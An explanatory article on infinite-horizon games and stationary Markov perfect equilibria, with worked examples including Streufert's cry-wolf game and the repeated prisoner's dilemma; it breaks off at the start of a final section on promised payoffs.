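# Endless games built from finite stages, and when they have stationary equilibria

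## Stages, states, discounting and equilibrium

Game theory studies situations, called games, in which several people or organisations make choices and the result for each depends on the choices of all. Some games end after a fixed number of moves, while others have no last move. Airlines that set fares on the same route will set them again next month, villages that fish the same lake will fish it again next year, and a buyer and a seller may keep exchanging offers until one accepts. Since the 1950s, economists and mathematicians have studied such endless games, or infinite-horizon games, by dividing them into finite stages and linking the stages through the payoffs still to come. In the most convenient kind of solution, which many endless games have but some do not, players do the same thing whenever they are in the same circumstances.

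The cutting is necessary because backward induction, the standard method for finite games, has to start from a last move. One works out what the player there would do, takes that choice as settled, and goes back one move at a time to the beginning. In an endless game a player may have no last decision, and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, trace the method's failure to this. They study games in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, and prove that the method works even in infinite games of this kind if every player moves only finitely often along every path of play.

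### Stages, states and histories

In each period t = 0, 1, 2, and so on, the players play a stage game, which is a finite game with its own players, actions and payoffs. The state, a summary of the past, determines which stage game they play. For the villages, the state might be the number of fish in the lake. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the actions just taken.

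*Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2017) sets out the order of events in a stochastic game. Chance draws a state, the players see it and choose their actions, each player collects a stage payoff, and chance draws the next state. If there is only one state, the players face the same stage game every time, and the game is a repeated game.

The history is the full record of states and actions so far. A strategy specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history that could arise. Two players with two actions each can produce four outcomes per period, so a strategy for their repeated game must cover more than a million possible histories after ten periods. A stationary strategy prescribes the same (possibly random) action whenever the same state recurs, whatever the date or history, so in a repeated game, which has only one state,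 it specifies just one such action.

### Discounting

An endless stream of payoffs can add up to infinity, which leaves no way to compare one stream with another. The usual remedy is a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a payoff shrinks for each period of delay. If u(s_t, a_t) stands for a player's stage payoff in period t, when the state is s_t and the players take the actions a_t, the player's total payoff is

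U = u(s_0, a_0) + δ u(s_1, a_1) + δ² u(s_2, a_2) + … = Σ δ^t u(s_t, a_t).

A player who receives 3 in every period has a total of 3/(1−δ), which is 30 when δ is 0.9. Many authors multiply the sum by (1−δ) and work with the average payoff

(1−δ) Σ δ^t u(s_t, a_t),

which turns the 30 back into 3. The factor changes no player's ranking of outcomes. Its use, as Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out, is that it keeps the payoffs of the long game on the same scale as those of the stage game.

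Game theorists usually interpret δ as patience. A player with δ = 0.9 values a payoff of 10 next period as much as 9 now. But δ can also be the probability that play continues. Suppose that the players are perfectly patient and that after each period the game continues with probability δ and otherwise ends. They reach period t with probability δ^t, so the expected sum of their undiscounted payoffs is again Σ δ^t u(s_t, a_t). With δ = 0.9, such a game lasts ten periods on average. It ends almost surely, but the analysis depends on the fact that no period is known in advance to be the last. If the players are also impatient, δ is the product of the two factors, so an impatience factor of 0.95 and a continuation probability of 0.98 give δ = 0.931.

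The second reading requires a constant, known continuation probability. If the players think it equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, they expect to reach period 1 with probability 0.70, period 2 with probability 0.53 and period 3 with probability 0.427. The effective discount factor from one period to the next rises from 0.70 to about 0.76 and then 0.81, so no single δ describes it. *Why wait?* (2026), a study of waiting decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, identifies this averaging over uncertain hazards as one source of the declining discount rates that psychologists call hyperbolic discounting.

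### Equilibrium and the one-stage problem

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. In games with many periods this is too weak, because a player's strategy can rely on a threat that would be foolish to carry out. For example, a shop might deter a rival by promising to give its goods away forever if the rival opens next door. If the rival stays out, the shop never has to keep the promise. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines it as a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those that the strategies would never produce. A stationary equilibrium, short for stationary Markov perfect equilibrium, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a stationary strategy.

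The device that makes these equilibria tractable is the continuation payoff: what a player expects from the rest of the game after the current stage, given everyone's strategies. When all strategies are stationary, the continuation payoff depends only on the next state, so one number V(s) per player and state is enough. Add it, discounted, to each outcome of the stage game, and the result is the auxiliary one-shot game, in which actions a in state s pay

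u(s, a) + δ × (expected value of V at the next state).

A small example of Garrido-Merchán's has two players, two states and δ = 0.9. Whatever one player wins the other loses, and whatever they do, the state switches every period. In state 0 they play matching pennies, a guessing game whose value to the first player is 0. In state 1 they play a different game, in which the first player's payoffs are 0 and 3 in the top row and 2 and −1 in the bottom row. By choosing each row half the time the first player can secure an average of 1 there, and the opponent can hold the first player to 1. The whole endless game then comes down to two lines:

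V(0) = 0 + 0.9 V(1)

V(1) = 1 + 0.9 V(0)

The solution is V(0) ≈ 4.74 and V(1) ≈ 5.26. We can check V(1) by adding 0.9 × 4.74 ≈ 4.26 to every payoff in state 1. The resulting auxiliary game has entries 4.26, 7.26, 6.26 and 3.26, and its value is 5.26, which matches V(1). The players' own play produces the future they expect, and they need to look only one stage ahead to find their best actions.

If the game had a fixed last period, the values would depend on the time left. State 1 would be worth 1 with one period left and 1.81 with three left, and its value would approach 5.26 as the number of remaining periods grew. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) restates the general result that, with a finite horizon, backward induction yields an equilibrium whose strategies depend on the state and the remaining time. In an endless game the remaining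 time is always the same, so a rule that depends on the state alone looks natural.

The example is easy because the actions do not affect the next state, so the future adds the same constant to every outcome. Usually it does not. A village that takes a large catch today changes tomorrow's stock, and an action that is best in the stage game may be a poor one in the auxiliary game. (Some authors, Garrido-Merchán among them, use "stage game" for both.)

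### Continuity at infinity

The one-stage method compares actions at a single stage and holds later behaviour fixed. To conclude that no longer and more elaborate deviation pays either, one needs some limit on how much the distant future matters. The usual condition is continuity at infinity. For every ε > 0, however small, there must be a date T such that

|U(h) − U(h′)| < ε whenever the endless histories h and h′ agree in their first T periods.

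This must hold for every player. Otherwise, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show, a player may be able to gain by deviating at infinitely many stages even when no player can gain by deviating at a single stage.

Bounded stage payoffs and a discount factor below 1 are enough to guarantee the condition. Suppose that no stage payoff is larger than C or smaller than −C. Two histories that agree in periods 0 to T−1 can differ by at most 2C in each later period, so

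|U(h) − U(h′)| ≤ 2C(δ^T + δ^(T+1) + …) = 2Cδ^T/(1−δ),

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows. With C = 1 and δ = 0.9, everything that happens after the first 73 periods can change a player's total by less than 0.01. Maskin and Tirole give discounting at a constant rate as an example that meets the condition, but the bound on payoffs matters too: if the sums at stake double every period, a discount factor of 0.9 cannot contain them. Players who care only about their long-run average payoff also violate it, since for them no finite number of periods counts at all.

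Continuity at infinity justifies working with a truncated game, which is the endless game with play fixed after stage T. Truncation introduces a small error, so the argument often uses ε-equilibria of the truncated games, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. In *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, which first appeared in 1983, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) obtain the subgame-perfect equilibria of endless games as limits of these ε-equilibria. He and Sun (2020) credit them with the basic existence result that, under continuity at infinity, an endless game with finitely many actions has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The result does not guarantee that this equilibrium is stationary.

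### Three uses of the word "stationary"

Economists apply the word to environments, to preferences and to strategies, and a claim about one is easily taken for a claim about another.

A stationary environment is a game whose payoffs, transitions and discounting do not depend on the date. Maskin and Tirole describe such games as looking the same from any period onward, which is possible only if the game never ends. A game with seasons, such as one where fish breed in spring, can be made stationary by treating a whole year as a single period or by making the season part of the state.

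A person's time preferences are stationary if delaying two dated rewards by the same amount never reverses the person's ranking of them. Someone who prefers 100 euros today to 110 tomorrow, but 110 in thirty-one days to 100 in thirty, violates stationarity. Discounting with a constant δ satisfies it, because an extra delay of k periods multiplies both sides of the comparison by δ^k. Two related properties often go by the same name. Time invariance means that the ranking of rewards at given delays does not depend on the date of the choice. Time consistency means that a person still agrees later with their earlier plan. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* points out that stationarity and time invariance together imply time consistency, but the converse fails.

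People can be time consistent without having stationary preferences, and can have stationary preferences without being time consistent. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) offered experimental subjects smaller rewards soon or larger ones later, in a design that could identify each property separately. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices, and about half of the subjects with inconsistent choices had stationary preferences. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that stationarity, unlike time consistency, has no intuitive appeal as a demand on preferences. A constant δ is therefore a convenient but substantive assumption about the players.

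A stationary strategy, as already defined, depends only on the state. A Markov strategy, in He and Sun's usage, can also depend on the period, so it may prescribe one action in state s in period 5 and another in the same state in period 6.

A stationary environment and players who discount at a constant rate do not by themselves guarantee a stationary equilibrium. If all players but one use stationary strategies, the remaining player faces what Garrido-Merchán identifies as a Markov decision process, a one-person problem with a fixed transition rule. With finitely many states and actions, such a problem always has a stationary best plan, so no player gains by being the first to make their actions depend on the date. But an equilibrium requires stationary strategies that are simultaneously best replies to one another. The continuation payoffs determine how the players act in each auxiliary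 game, their actions determine the continuation payoffs, and the two must match in every state.

Fink and Takahashi proved independently in 1964 that a discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions always has a stationary equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) states the theorem for every discount factor below 1. With a continuum of states, there is sometimes no stationary equilibrium. He and Sun's 2017 paper cites a discounted game that has none, even though it has finitely many players and actions and meets all the usual technical conditions.

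### The case for stationary strategies, and the case against

Maskin and Tirole made the fullest argument for equilibria in strategies that depend only on the state, which they call Markov perfect equilibria. Their argument is partly practical. Endless games tend to have many subgame-perfect equilibria, and the restriction often removes most of them, which gives a model more predictive power. It also lets economists study how a state variable such as a firm's capacity affects competition, without interference from unrelated features of the past. The restricted models have fewer variables, so they are easier to estimate from data and to simulate, and economists can test the restriction itself statistically and experimentally.

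Markov strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, since no player tracks a variable merely because the others do. They also follow the principle that "bygones are bygones", meaning that players should act the same way after any two histories that leave them with the same options and the same preferences over those options. Maskin and Tirole add that minor causes should have minor effects.

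All this depends on what counts as the state. If the state were the entire history, every strategy would depend only on the state, and the restriction would rule nothing out. Maskin and Tirole therefore derive the state from the payoffs. They group two histories together when each player would rank their own future plans the same way after both, provided that the other players treat the two histories alike. They prove that there is a single coarsest grouping of this kind. The resulting state includes the size of the fish stock, but not who caught the missing fish, unless that affects someone's payoffs from now on.

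They also note that a tiny change in payoffs can make every detail of the past slightly relevant, in which case their definition excludes nothing. They respond with a robustness theorem, which shows that if the payoffs of a typical game are slightly perturbed, the new game has an almost Markovian equilibrium close to the original equilibrium. This makes it reasonable to select equilibria in which small influences stay small, though someone who rejects the principle about minor causes has no reason to do so.

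The more serious objection is that stationary strategies rule out reward and punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a simple scheme, due to the economist James Friedman, that sustains cooperation in a repeated game: the players cooperate until someone deviates, then play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game permanently. The scheme requires players to remember who did what, but the state in a repeated game does not record this. Garrido-Merchán notes that the stationary equilibria of a repeated game are therefore exactly those in which the players choose a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every period. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to explain cartels, treaties or informal agreements over a shared lake. Maskin and Tirole do not deny that reward and punishment are interesting, and claim only that behaviour without them deserves equal study.

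Ariel Rubinstein, whose model of bargaining is a standard endless game, objected on different grounds, in a passage that Maskin and Tirole quote. Suppose one bargainer's stationary strategy is to demand half of the surplus, but this bargainer has demanded 60 per cent seventeen times in a row. The other must still expect a demand for half next time. Rubinstein concluded that stationarity assumes passive beliefs as well as simple behaviour, and removes the learning that games over time are meant to capture. Maskin and Tirole reply that his example is really about players unsure of each other's preferences, and that players do revise their beliefs in the version of their concept for such games. Their reply deals with learning but not with punishment, since players who know each other's payoffs perfectly can still make tomorrow's cooperation depend on today's.

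## The cry-wolf game: cutting an endless game into finite pieces

In Garrido-Merchán's two-state example, the stages are easy to see because the players move once per period, at the same time, and then learn the result. Other games are harder to divide because a single day may contain several moves, some hidden from other players, and one of those moves may end the game. Streufert (2023), in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*, gives a rule for dividing such games and a method for checking an equilibrium one piece at a time. His main example comes from the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

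### One day and its payoffs

Each morning a wolf decides whether to attack a kid who lives in a town. If the wolf attacks, the kid cries "Wolf!" involuntarily. If the wolf stays away, the kid chooses whether to give a false cry or stay silent. When the town hears a cry, it cannot tell whether the cry is true, and it decides whether to run to the rescue or stay home. An attack ends the game, whatever the town does. After any other day, the players all know what happened and start again the next morning, with a discount factor of 0.1.

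Three of the outcomes matter most for the equilibrium below:

| Outcome of the day | Wolf | Kid | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cry, town runs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| False cry, town stays at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Attack, town stays at home (game ends) | 0.5556 | 0 | 0 |

The kid also gets 0.2 from a day of silence. The figure 0.5556 is the value of receiving 0.5 every day forever, 0.5/(1−0.1), because in Streufert's story the wolf enjoys the reward of a successful attack permanently.

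On a tree diagram, each day has eight branches: two for the wolf, two for the kid, and four for the town, which has two actions at each of two points it cannot tell apart. A day can end in five ways. Two finish the game and three lead to a new morning, so the number of possible mornings triples each day and reaches 59,049 after ten days.

### Where to cut

A subgame is a part of the game that can stand alone. It begins at a single point, and no player who moves later confuses a point inside it with a point outside. Streufert calls this starting point a subroot. Every morning is a subroot, because all the players know what happened before. The point where the kid decides whether to cry is not a subroot. The kid knows what has happened so far, but a town that then hears a cry cannot rule out an attack, which lies on a different branch of the tree.

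The piece that belongs to a subroot contains every branch from that subroot onwards, except those that come after a later subroot:

piece at t = (all branches from t on) − (all branches from any later subroot on).

In the cry-wolf game, this gives one piece per morning, each with the same eight branches. A route through a piece may lead to another subroot or to the end of the game, or in some games go on forever without reaching either. Streufert's pieces can differ, so the method also covers games that change from day to day.

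The subtraction is legitimate because Streufert writes the game as a set of entries instead of a tree. His companion paper, *Specifying a Game-Theoretic Extensive Form as an Abstract 5-ary Relation* (2023), turns each branch into an entry with five items: the player, the situation as that player sees it, the decision point, the action, and the point that follows. A set of such entries is a pentaform if it satisfies eight axioms, one of which is that each situation belongs to exactly one player. Any subset of a pentaform automatically satisfies six of the eight, so only two need checking when one cuts a game up. Each daily piece of the cry-wolf game is itself a pentaform. Every branch of the game belongs to exactly one piece, and the union of the pieces is the whole game.

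### Four properties of the values

Suppose the wolf never attacks, the kid always cries and the town never runs. These strategies are stationary, since each player does the same thing every day. Showing directly that they form an equilibrium would require comparing each player's strategy with all of its uncountably many alternatives.

Streufert instead assigns each player a value at each morning, equal to the player's past payoffs plus the discounted continuation payoff. On the first morning, the values are 0.5556 for the wolf, 0.2222 for the kid and 0.4444 for the town. On the morning after the kid has fooled the town into running, the wolf's value is again 0.5556, but the kid's is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2222 = 0.4222 and the town's is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4444 = 0.2444.

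*Admissible* values lie between the lowest and highest total payoffs that the player could still receive. On the morning after the successful trick, an attack would leave the kid with a total of 0.4556 if the town came and 0.4 if it did not, and the kid's value of 0.4222 lies between these.

*Persistent* values stay the same along the path that the strategies produce. If the strategies lead from one morning to another, the two mornings must have equal values. If the strategies end the game that day, the value must equal the final payoff. Here each morning leads to another that follows an ignored false cry. From the first morning, the kid collects 0.2 and then expects 0.1 × 0.2222, which again adds up to 0.2222.

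Values are *authentic* if they equal the payoffs the strategies actually yield. On the morning after the trick, the kid's payoffs add up to 0.4 + 0.02 + 0.002 + …, or 0.4222, as required.

The last property is that the strategies are *piecewise Nash*, which means that no one gains by deviating within a day. Here, a day is a finite game in which reaching a new morning gives each player their value from that morning. This is the auxiliary one-shot game with past payoffs added. On the morning after the trick, the town would stay at home, so the wolf gets 0.5556 whether it attacks or not. The kid gets 0.4222 by either crying wolf or staying silent. The town gets 0.2444 if it stays at home and 0.2244 if it runs.

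The same test rules out other strategies. Suppose the wolf never attacks and the kid always cries. If the town always ran, it would get 0.2 a day, or 0.2222 in total. If it ignored only the first cry, it would get 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2222 = 0.4222, so always running cannot be part of an equilibrium with these wolf and kid strategies.

The equilibrium is rather fragile because the wolf and the kid are exactly indifferent, and a slightly better reward for a successful attack would bring the wolf into town. Subgame perfection also does not test the town's response to a real attack, since no subgame begins at that point.

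### From the values to an equilibrium

Authenticity involves an endless sum, but admissibility and persistence require only rough bounds and a comparison of neighbouring mornings. Streufert's first theorem states that values that are both admissible and persistent are authentic if the game is upper-convergent and lower-convergent, two conditions on the distant future. His second theorem, which needs only lower-convergence, states that a strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when some value function is authentic for it and makes it Nash in every piece.

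Together, the theorems show that in a game that meets both conditions, a profile is subgame perfect if and only if there are admissible values that persist under it and make it Nash in every piece. For a single player with perfect information, persistence and Nash play in each piece amount to the Bellman equation, the standard tool of dynamic programming.

The theorems apply only to pure strategies, in which players do not randomise, and they exclude moves by chance. They characterise equilibria but do not guarantee that one exists. Garrido-Merchán's example includes matching pennies, which has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so every candidate would fail Streufert's test.

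The two convergence conditions concern what remains possible as play proceeds along a given path Z. At each point x on Z, consider all the complete paths Z′ that pass through x. For every player's payoff u,

upper-convergence: the highest u(Z′) tends to u(Z) as x moves along Z;

lower-convergence: the lowest u(Z′) tends to u(Z) as x moves along Z.

"Highest" and "lowest" mean the supremum and infimum, since there may be no single best or worst path. The first condition requires good surprises to become negligible eventually, and the second requires the same of bad surprises. In the cry-wolf game, each day settles one more decimal place of a player's total, so after three days, later days can change it by less than 0.001. Continuity at infinity is stronger because it covers both kinds of surprise and uses a single cut-off date for all paths.

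### Ann and Bob

Streufert uses two one-player games to show what can go wrong. Each day Ann can continue or stop. Stopping ends the game and gives her a payoff of 1. If she never stops, she gets 0. There is no discounting, so she can still get 1 however long she waits, and upper-convergence fails.

Suppose Ann continues every day, and we assign each day the value 1. This value is admissible, because she could still get 1, and persistent, because today's value equals tomorrow's. Continuing even looks optimal, since stopping gives her 1 and continuing leads to a day with value 1. But she gets 0, because each day's value depends on the next day's and she never stops.

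Bob faces the opposite situation. His payoff is −1 if he stops on any day and 0 if he never stops. Suppose he plans to stop at every opportunity. The true value of this plan is −1 on every day, so the values are authentic. If he continues today but keeps to his plan tomorrow, he still gets −1. Any finite number of deviations gives the same result, because he still stops eventually. He can get 0 only by continuing forever. Lower-convergence fails here because a loss of 1 remains possible at every point on the endless path.

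Discounting removes Bob's difficulty. If stopping on day t gives him a payoff of −0.9^t, waiting one day improves his payoff from −1 to −0.9 on day 0, and from −0.9 to −0.81 on day 1. A single deviation is then enough to show that his plan is bad.

### One round, then the same game again

Streufert starts with the whole tree and cuts it. In *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games*, Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2017) instead build the endless game from a single round. They use open games, which are components that can be joined much as programmers join pieces of code.

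An open game has a set Σ of strategies, a set Y of possible outcomes, a rule that gives the outcome of each strategy, and an equilibrium rule. The equilibrium rule takes any function k from outcomes to payoffs and returns the strategies that are optimal under k. Because the game doesn't fix the payoffs, k can include those from later rounds. The general definition also includes an incoming state and a payoff passed back to earlier games, but Ghani and colleagues drop both to simplify their treatment of endless games.

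This flexibility is necessary because one cannot find the equilibria of a long game by stringing together the equilibria of its rounds. As Ghani and colleagues point out, the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma has cooperative equilibria even though the single round has none. Later rounds must also be able to respond to earlier ones, so their method attaches a separate copy of the next game to each possible outcome of the first. It incorporates subgame perfection by requiring equilibrium in every copy, including those the players never reach.

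If G is the single round and G_ω the endless game, then

G_ω ≅ (Y → G_ω) ∘ G.

Read from right to left, the formula describes playing G and then, for each outcome in Y, playing the whole endless game again. The sign ≅ means that the two sides have the same structure.

Here, a coalgebra is any game that unfolds into one round of G followed by another game of the same kind for each outcome. Ghani and colleagues prove that the endless game is the final coalgebra, meaning that every other coalgebra can be translated into it in exactly one way. A strategy for the endless game specifies what to do in the next round after every finite list of earlier outcomes, and a play is an endless sequence of outcomes.

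They define equilibrium in a similar way. A strategy is in equilibrium if its first-round part is optimal given what it prescribes later, and if what remains of the strategy after every possible outcome is also in equilibrium. This definition is circular, so several sets of strategies might satisfy it. The empty set does, since without any equilibrium strategies for tomorrow there can be none for today. Ghani and colleagues take the largest set, which mathematicians call the greatest fixed point. One can find it by starting with all strategies, then removing those that fail in the first round, those that fail in the second round after some outcome, and so on. (Economists find the equilibrium payoffs of repeated games as a greatest fixed point too.)

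The construction works for any way of assigning payoffs to endless sequences, with or without discounting. Because it is this general, Bob's problem returns. Suppose he makes a choice every day, and his payoff is 0 if he never chooses to stop and −1 otherwise. The strategy "always stop" survives every round of removal, because he will choose to stop tomorrow and so gets −1 whatever he does today. It therefore counts as an equilibrium in the sense of the greatest fixed point, although Bob could do better by never stopping. In 2017 Ghani and colleagues left the exact relation to subgame-perfect equilibrium for later work.

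### Does the one-shot deviation principle need continuity?

Under the one-shot deviation principle, a strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player can gain, in any subgame, by changing one action and then returning to the original strategy. The principle holds in every finite game but can fail in an endless one, as it does in Bob's game.

*Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2022) proves the principle for games in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, assuming that payoffs are continuous at infinity. Suppose a player can gain ε by deviating, perhaps at infinitely many points. By continuity, there is a date after which nothing can change the player's payoff by as much as ε. A player who follows the deviation until that date and then returns to the original strategy keeps some of the gain,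 so there is a profitable deviation with only finitely many changes.

Among the profitable deviations of this kind, choose one with as few changes as possible and look at its last change. If this change did not help in the subgame where it occurs, the player could drop it and still gain, which would contradict the choice of the smallest deviation. So it must be profitable on its own, and a single deviation pays. The first step fails for Bob. His gain from continuing forever is 1, but if he returns to his plan at any date, however late, the whole gain disappears. (Here one truncates the deviation; economists also truncate the game itself and take limits, notably in the theory of bargaining.)

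A 2017 paper by Abramsky and Winschel on infinite games without discounting appeared to show that the principle needs no such assumption. Capucci and colleagues reply that the paper does not quite prove this, because it uses "subgame-perfect equilibrium" for profiles in which no player can gain by changing the current action at any point, which is the one-shot condition itself. The usual definition requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, and Capucci and colleagues need continuity to derive that from the one-shot condition.

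A second difference makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. Abramsky and Winschel give payoffs only to plays that end, so they consider only strategies that always end the game after finitely many moves. Under that restriction the principle holds without continuity, even with the usual definition of equilibrium. Every permitted deviation leads to a finite play, so only finitely many of its changes affect the result, and the second step of the proof is enough. Bob may no longer continue forever, and stopping at once is as good as any other permitted strategy. But the restriction excludes infinitely repeated games, which never end.

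Continuity does not require discounting. In the dollar auction, another of Capucci and colleagues' examples, two players take turns choosing whether to bid, which costs 10 cents with no refund, or quit, which gives the other player a dollar. If neither ever quits, both players' losses grow without limit. The payoffs are still continuous at infinity if we measure distance so that a very large loss is close to an infinite one.

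Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that the proof needs only half of continuity. Their counterexample has two players who take turns at decision points 1, 2, 3 and so on, and always receive the same payoff. If someone stops at point n, each gets 1/n when n is even and −1/n when n is odd. If no one ever stops, each gets 1. Suppose player 1, who moves at the odd points, always continues, and player 2 always stops. The game then ends at point 2 and both get 1/2. Player 1 would get a negative payoff by stopping. If player 2 continued once, the game would end at point 4 and both would get 1/4. So no single deviation helps, but player 2 could get 1 by continuing forever.

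In this game, and in Bob's, the payoff jumps upwards at infinity, meaning that the endless path has a higher payoff than paths that follow it for a very long time and then stop. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove the one-shot deviation principle for preferences that rule out such jumps, a property called lower semi-continuity. The principle still holds when the jump is downward. Ann's payoff falls from 1 to 0 if she never stops, but she can see that stopping today would be better as long as she uses the true value of her strategy.

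Their proof requires that players see all earlier moves. Streufert's version allows hidden moves and considers deviations in which a player may change any of their actions within one piece but none outside it. Under lower-convergence, a profile is subgame perfect exactly when no such deviation benefits the player who makes it. In the cry-wolf game, it is therefore enough to check deviations that last a single day.

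### Games that do not divide this way

Streufert's pieces require that only finitely many decisions come before any given decision. This excludes games in continuous time, where there is no next moment at which to start a new piece, and games in which infinitely many people move at once.

In other games, the only subgame is the whole game. Streufert mentions poker and repeated games in which the players do not observe one another's actions. Such a game has only one piece, so his theorems are true of it but do not simplify it. Hidden information could cause the same problem in the cry-wolf game. If the wolf could not find out whether the town had run, it could not distinguish the morning after a rescue from the morning after an ignored cry, so neither morning could begin a piece.

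A third kind of game has no first stage. In *Games with infinite past*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan (2025) study games with stages …, −2, −1, 0. One player moves at each stage and sees everything that came before. They suggest this model for interactions with a long past and no clear beginning, such as the competition between Coca-Cola and Pepsi. The game has a last move, and only finitely many stages follow any given stage, so backward induction might seem ideal.

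However, a strategy may not produce any play. Suppose a single player chooses 0 or 1 at each stage and follows the rule "choose 0 if every earlier choice was 1, and otherwise choose 1". The choices cannot all be 1, because the rule would then have required a 0. But if the player chooses 0 at some stage, all the earlier choices must have been 1. The rule would then have required a 0 at the stage just before it as well, so no sequence of choices fits the rule. Other rules fit more than one sequence. For example, "repeat the previous choice" allows both an endless past of 0s and an endless past of 1s.

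Backward induction can produce the rule that no sequence of choices can satisfy. In one example, each choice of 1 adds to the player's payoff, and recent choices count more than distant ones, but a past of all 1s gives a payoff of zero. The player therefore wants to choose 0 once, as long ago as possible. Since there is always an earlier time to do so, the game has no equilibrium.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore define an equilibrium as a strategy profile together with a play that fits it, such that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game at every stage of that play. This definition considers only deviations at finitely many stages. A stronger definition also allows deviations at infinitely many stages, which caused the problem in Bob's game. The two definitions give the same equilibrium plays whenever at least two players move infinitely often along every play,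 because a deviating player is then still bound by what the others' strategies imply about the distant past.

An equilibrium exists if payoffs are continuous, so that the distant past has little effect on them, and if who moves at each stage depends only on finitely many earlier actions. Discounting backwards in time makes the payoffs continuous. The condition on who moves is also necessary for the result. In another example, player 1 makes all the choices before stage 0 and prefers 1s, but if all those choices are 1s, player 2 makes the last move and prefers 0. Player 1 should break the sequence once, as early as possible, but again there is no earliest time, so no equilibrium exists.

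Games that one player wins and the other loses also behave differently when the past is infinite. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that if such a game has a first stage and an endless future, one of the players has a winning strategy whenever the set of plays that player 1 wins is a Borel set, one that can be built from simple sets in countably many steps. For games with an infinite past, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when this set is in one of the two simplest levels of Borel sets, and they give a counterexample at the third. Roughly, each player in the counterexample wants to use a particular action, but only finitely many times, and the one who started using it earlier wins, so the loser could have won by starting earlier still.

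## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: replacing the future with promised payoffs

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every stage is the same and nothing the players do can change it or end the game. In each period, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and then each sees what the other did. They might be two firms that can keep their prices high or undercut each other. A player's payoff for one period is:

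| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting pays exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

A stationary equilibrium of a repeated game repeats a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so the only stationary equilibrium is permanent defection, which gives each player an average payoff of 1.

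A stationary equilibrium trivially exists in this game, but *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* points out that finding even one equilibrium can be hard in a game with several states. The drawback of stationarity here is that each player gets half the payoff of mutual cooperation.

### The threshold of one half

In this game, Friedman's scheme is known as grim trigger: a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Suppose both players use it. In average payoffs, a player who is thinking of defecting today compares

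cooperating: 2

defecting: (1−δ) × 3 + δ × 1 = 3 − 2δ.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ 1/2. The threat is credible because, after a defection, each player expects the other to defect whatever happens, so cooperating would bring 0 instead of 1 today and change nothing later. No player gains from a single deviation after any history, so the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If δ is the probability that play continues, δ = 1/2 means the game lasts two periods on average.

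In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) compare versions of the dilemma by rescaling the payoffs so that each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Two numbers then describe the game: g, the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. The threshold is g/(1+g), which does not depend on ℓ. In the game above, g and ℓ are both 1.

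### Strategies as small machines

Grim trigger is not stationary, but it requires very little memory. We can write it as an automaton, a machine with a few internal states, an action for each state, and a rule for moving between them. Grim trigger has two internal states, "intact" and "broken". It starts in "intact", where it cooperates, and stays there as long as both players cooperate. Any defection moves it to "broken", where it defects forever.

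If we count the machine's memory as part of the state of the game, the strategy becomes stationary, since it always prescribes cooperation in "intact" and defection in "broken". The continuation payoffs are 2 and 1. With δ = 0.6, the auxiliary one-shot game in "intact", with payoffs again as averages, is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0.6 |
| Player defects | 1.8 | 1 |

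Defection no longer dominates, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this one-shot game. In "broken", the continuation payoff is 1 whatever the players do, so defection still yields 0.4 more in each column.

Maskin and Tirole's definition rules out this enlarged state. It merges "intact" and "broken" because the players have the same options and stage payoffs in both, so permanent defection is again the only equilibrium. At the other extreme, the state can be the entire history. Garrido-Merchán observes that this turns any repeated game into a stochastic game, but the number of states grows exponentially with time, so the translation does not by itself provide a way to solve the game.

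Tit-for-tat, another two-state machine, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. It punishes defection, but the punishment is usually not credible. Suppose both players use it and one of them defects once. In the next period the wronged player defects while the other cooperates, and they swap roles every period after that. The wronged player's payoffs are then 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, with a discounted average of 3/(1+δ). Forgiving the defection would restore mutual cooperation and give an average of 2, which is higher if δ is above 1/2. If δ is below 1/2, a player gains by defecting against a cooperative partner. Tit-for-tat is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game only when δ is exactly 1/2.

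### Promises in place of histories

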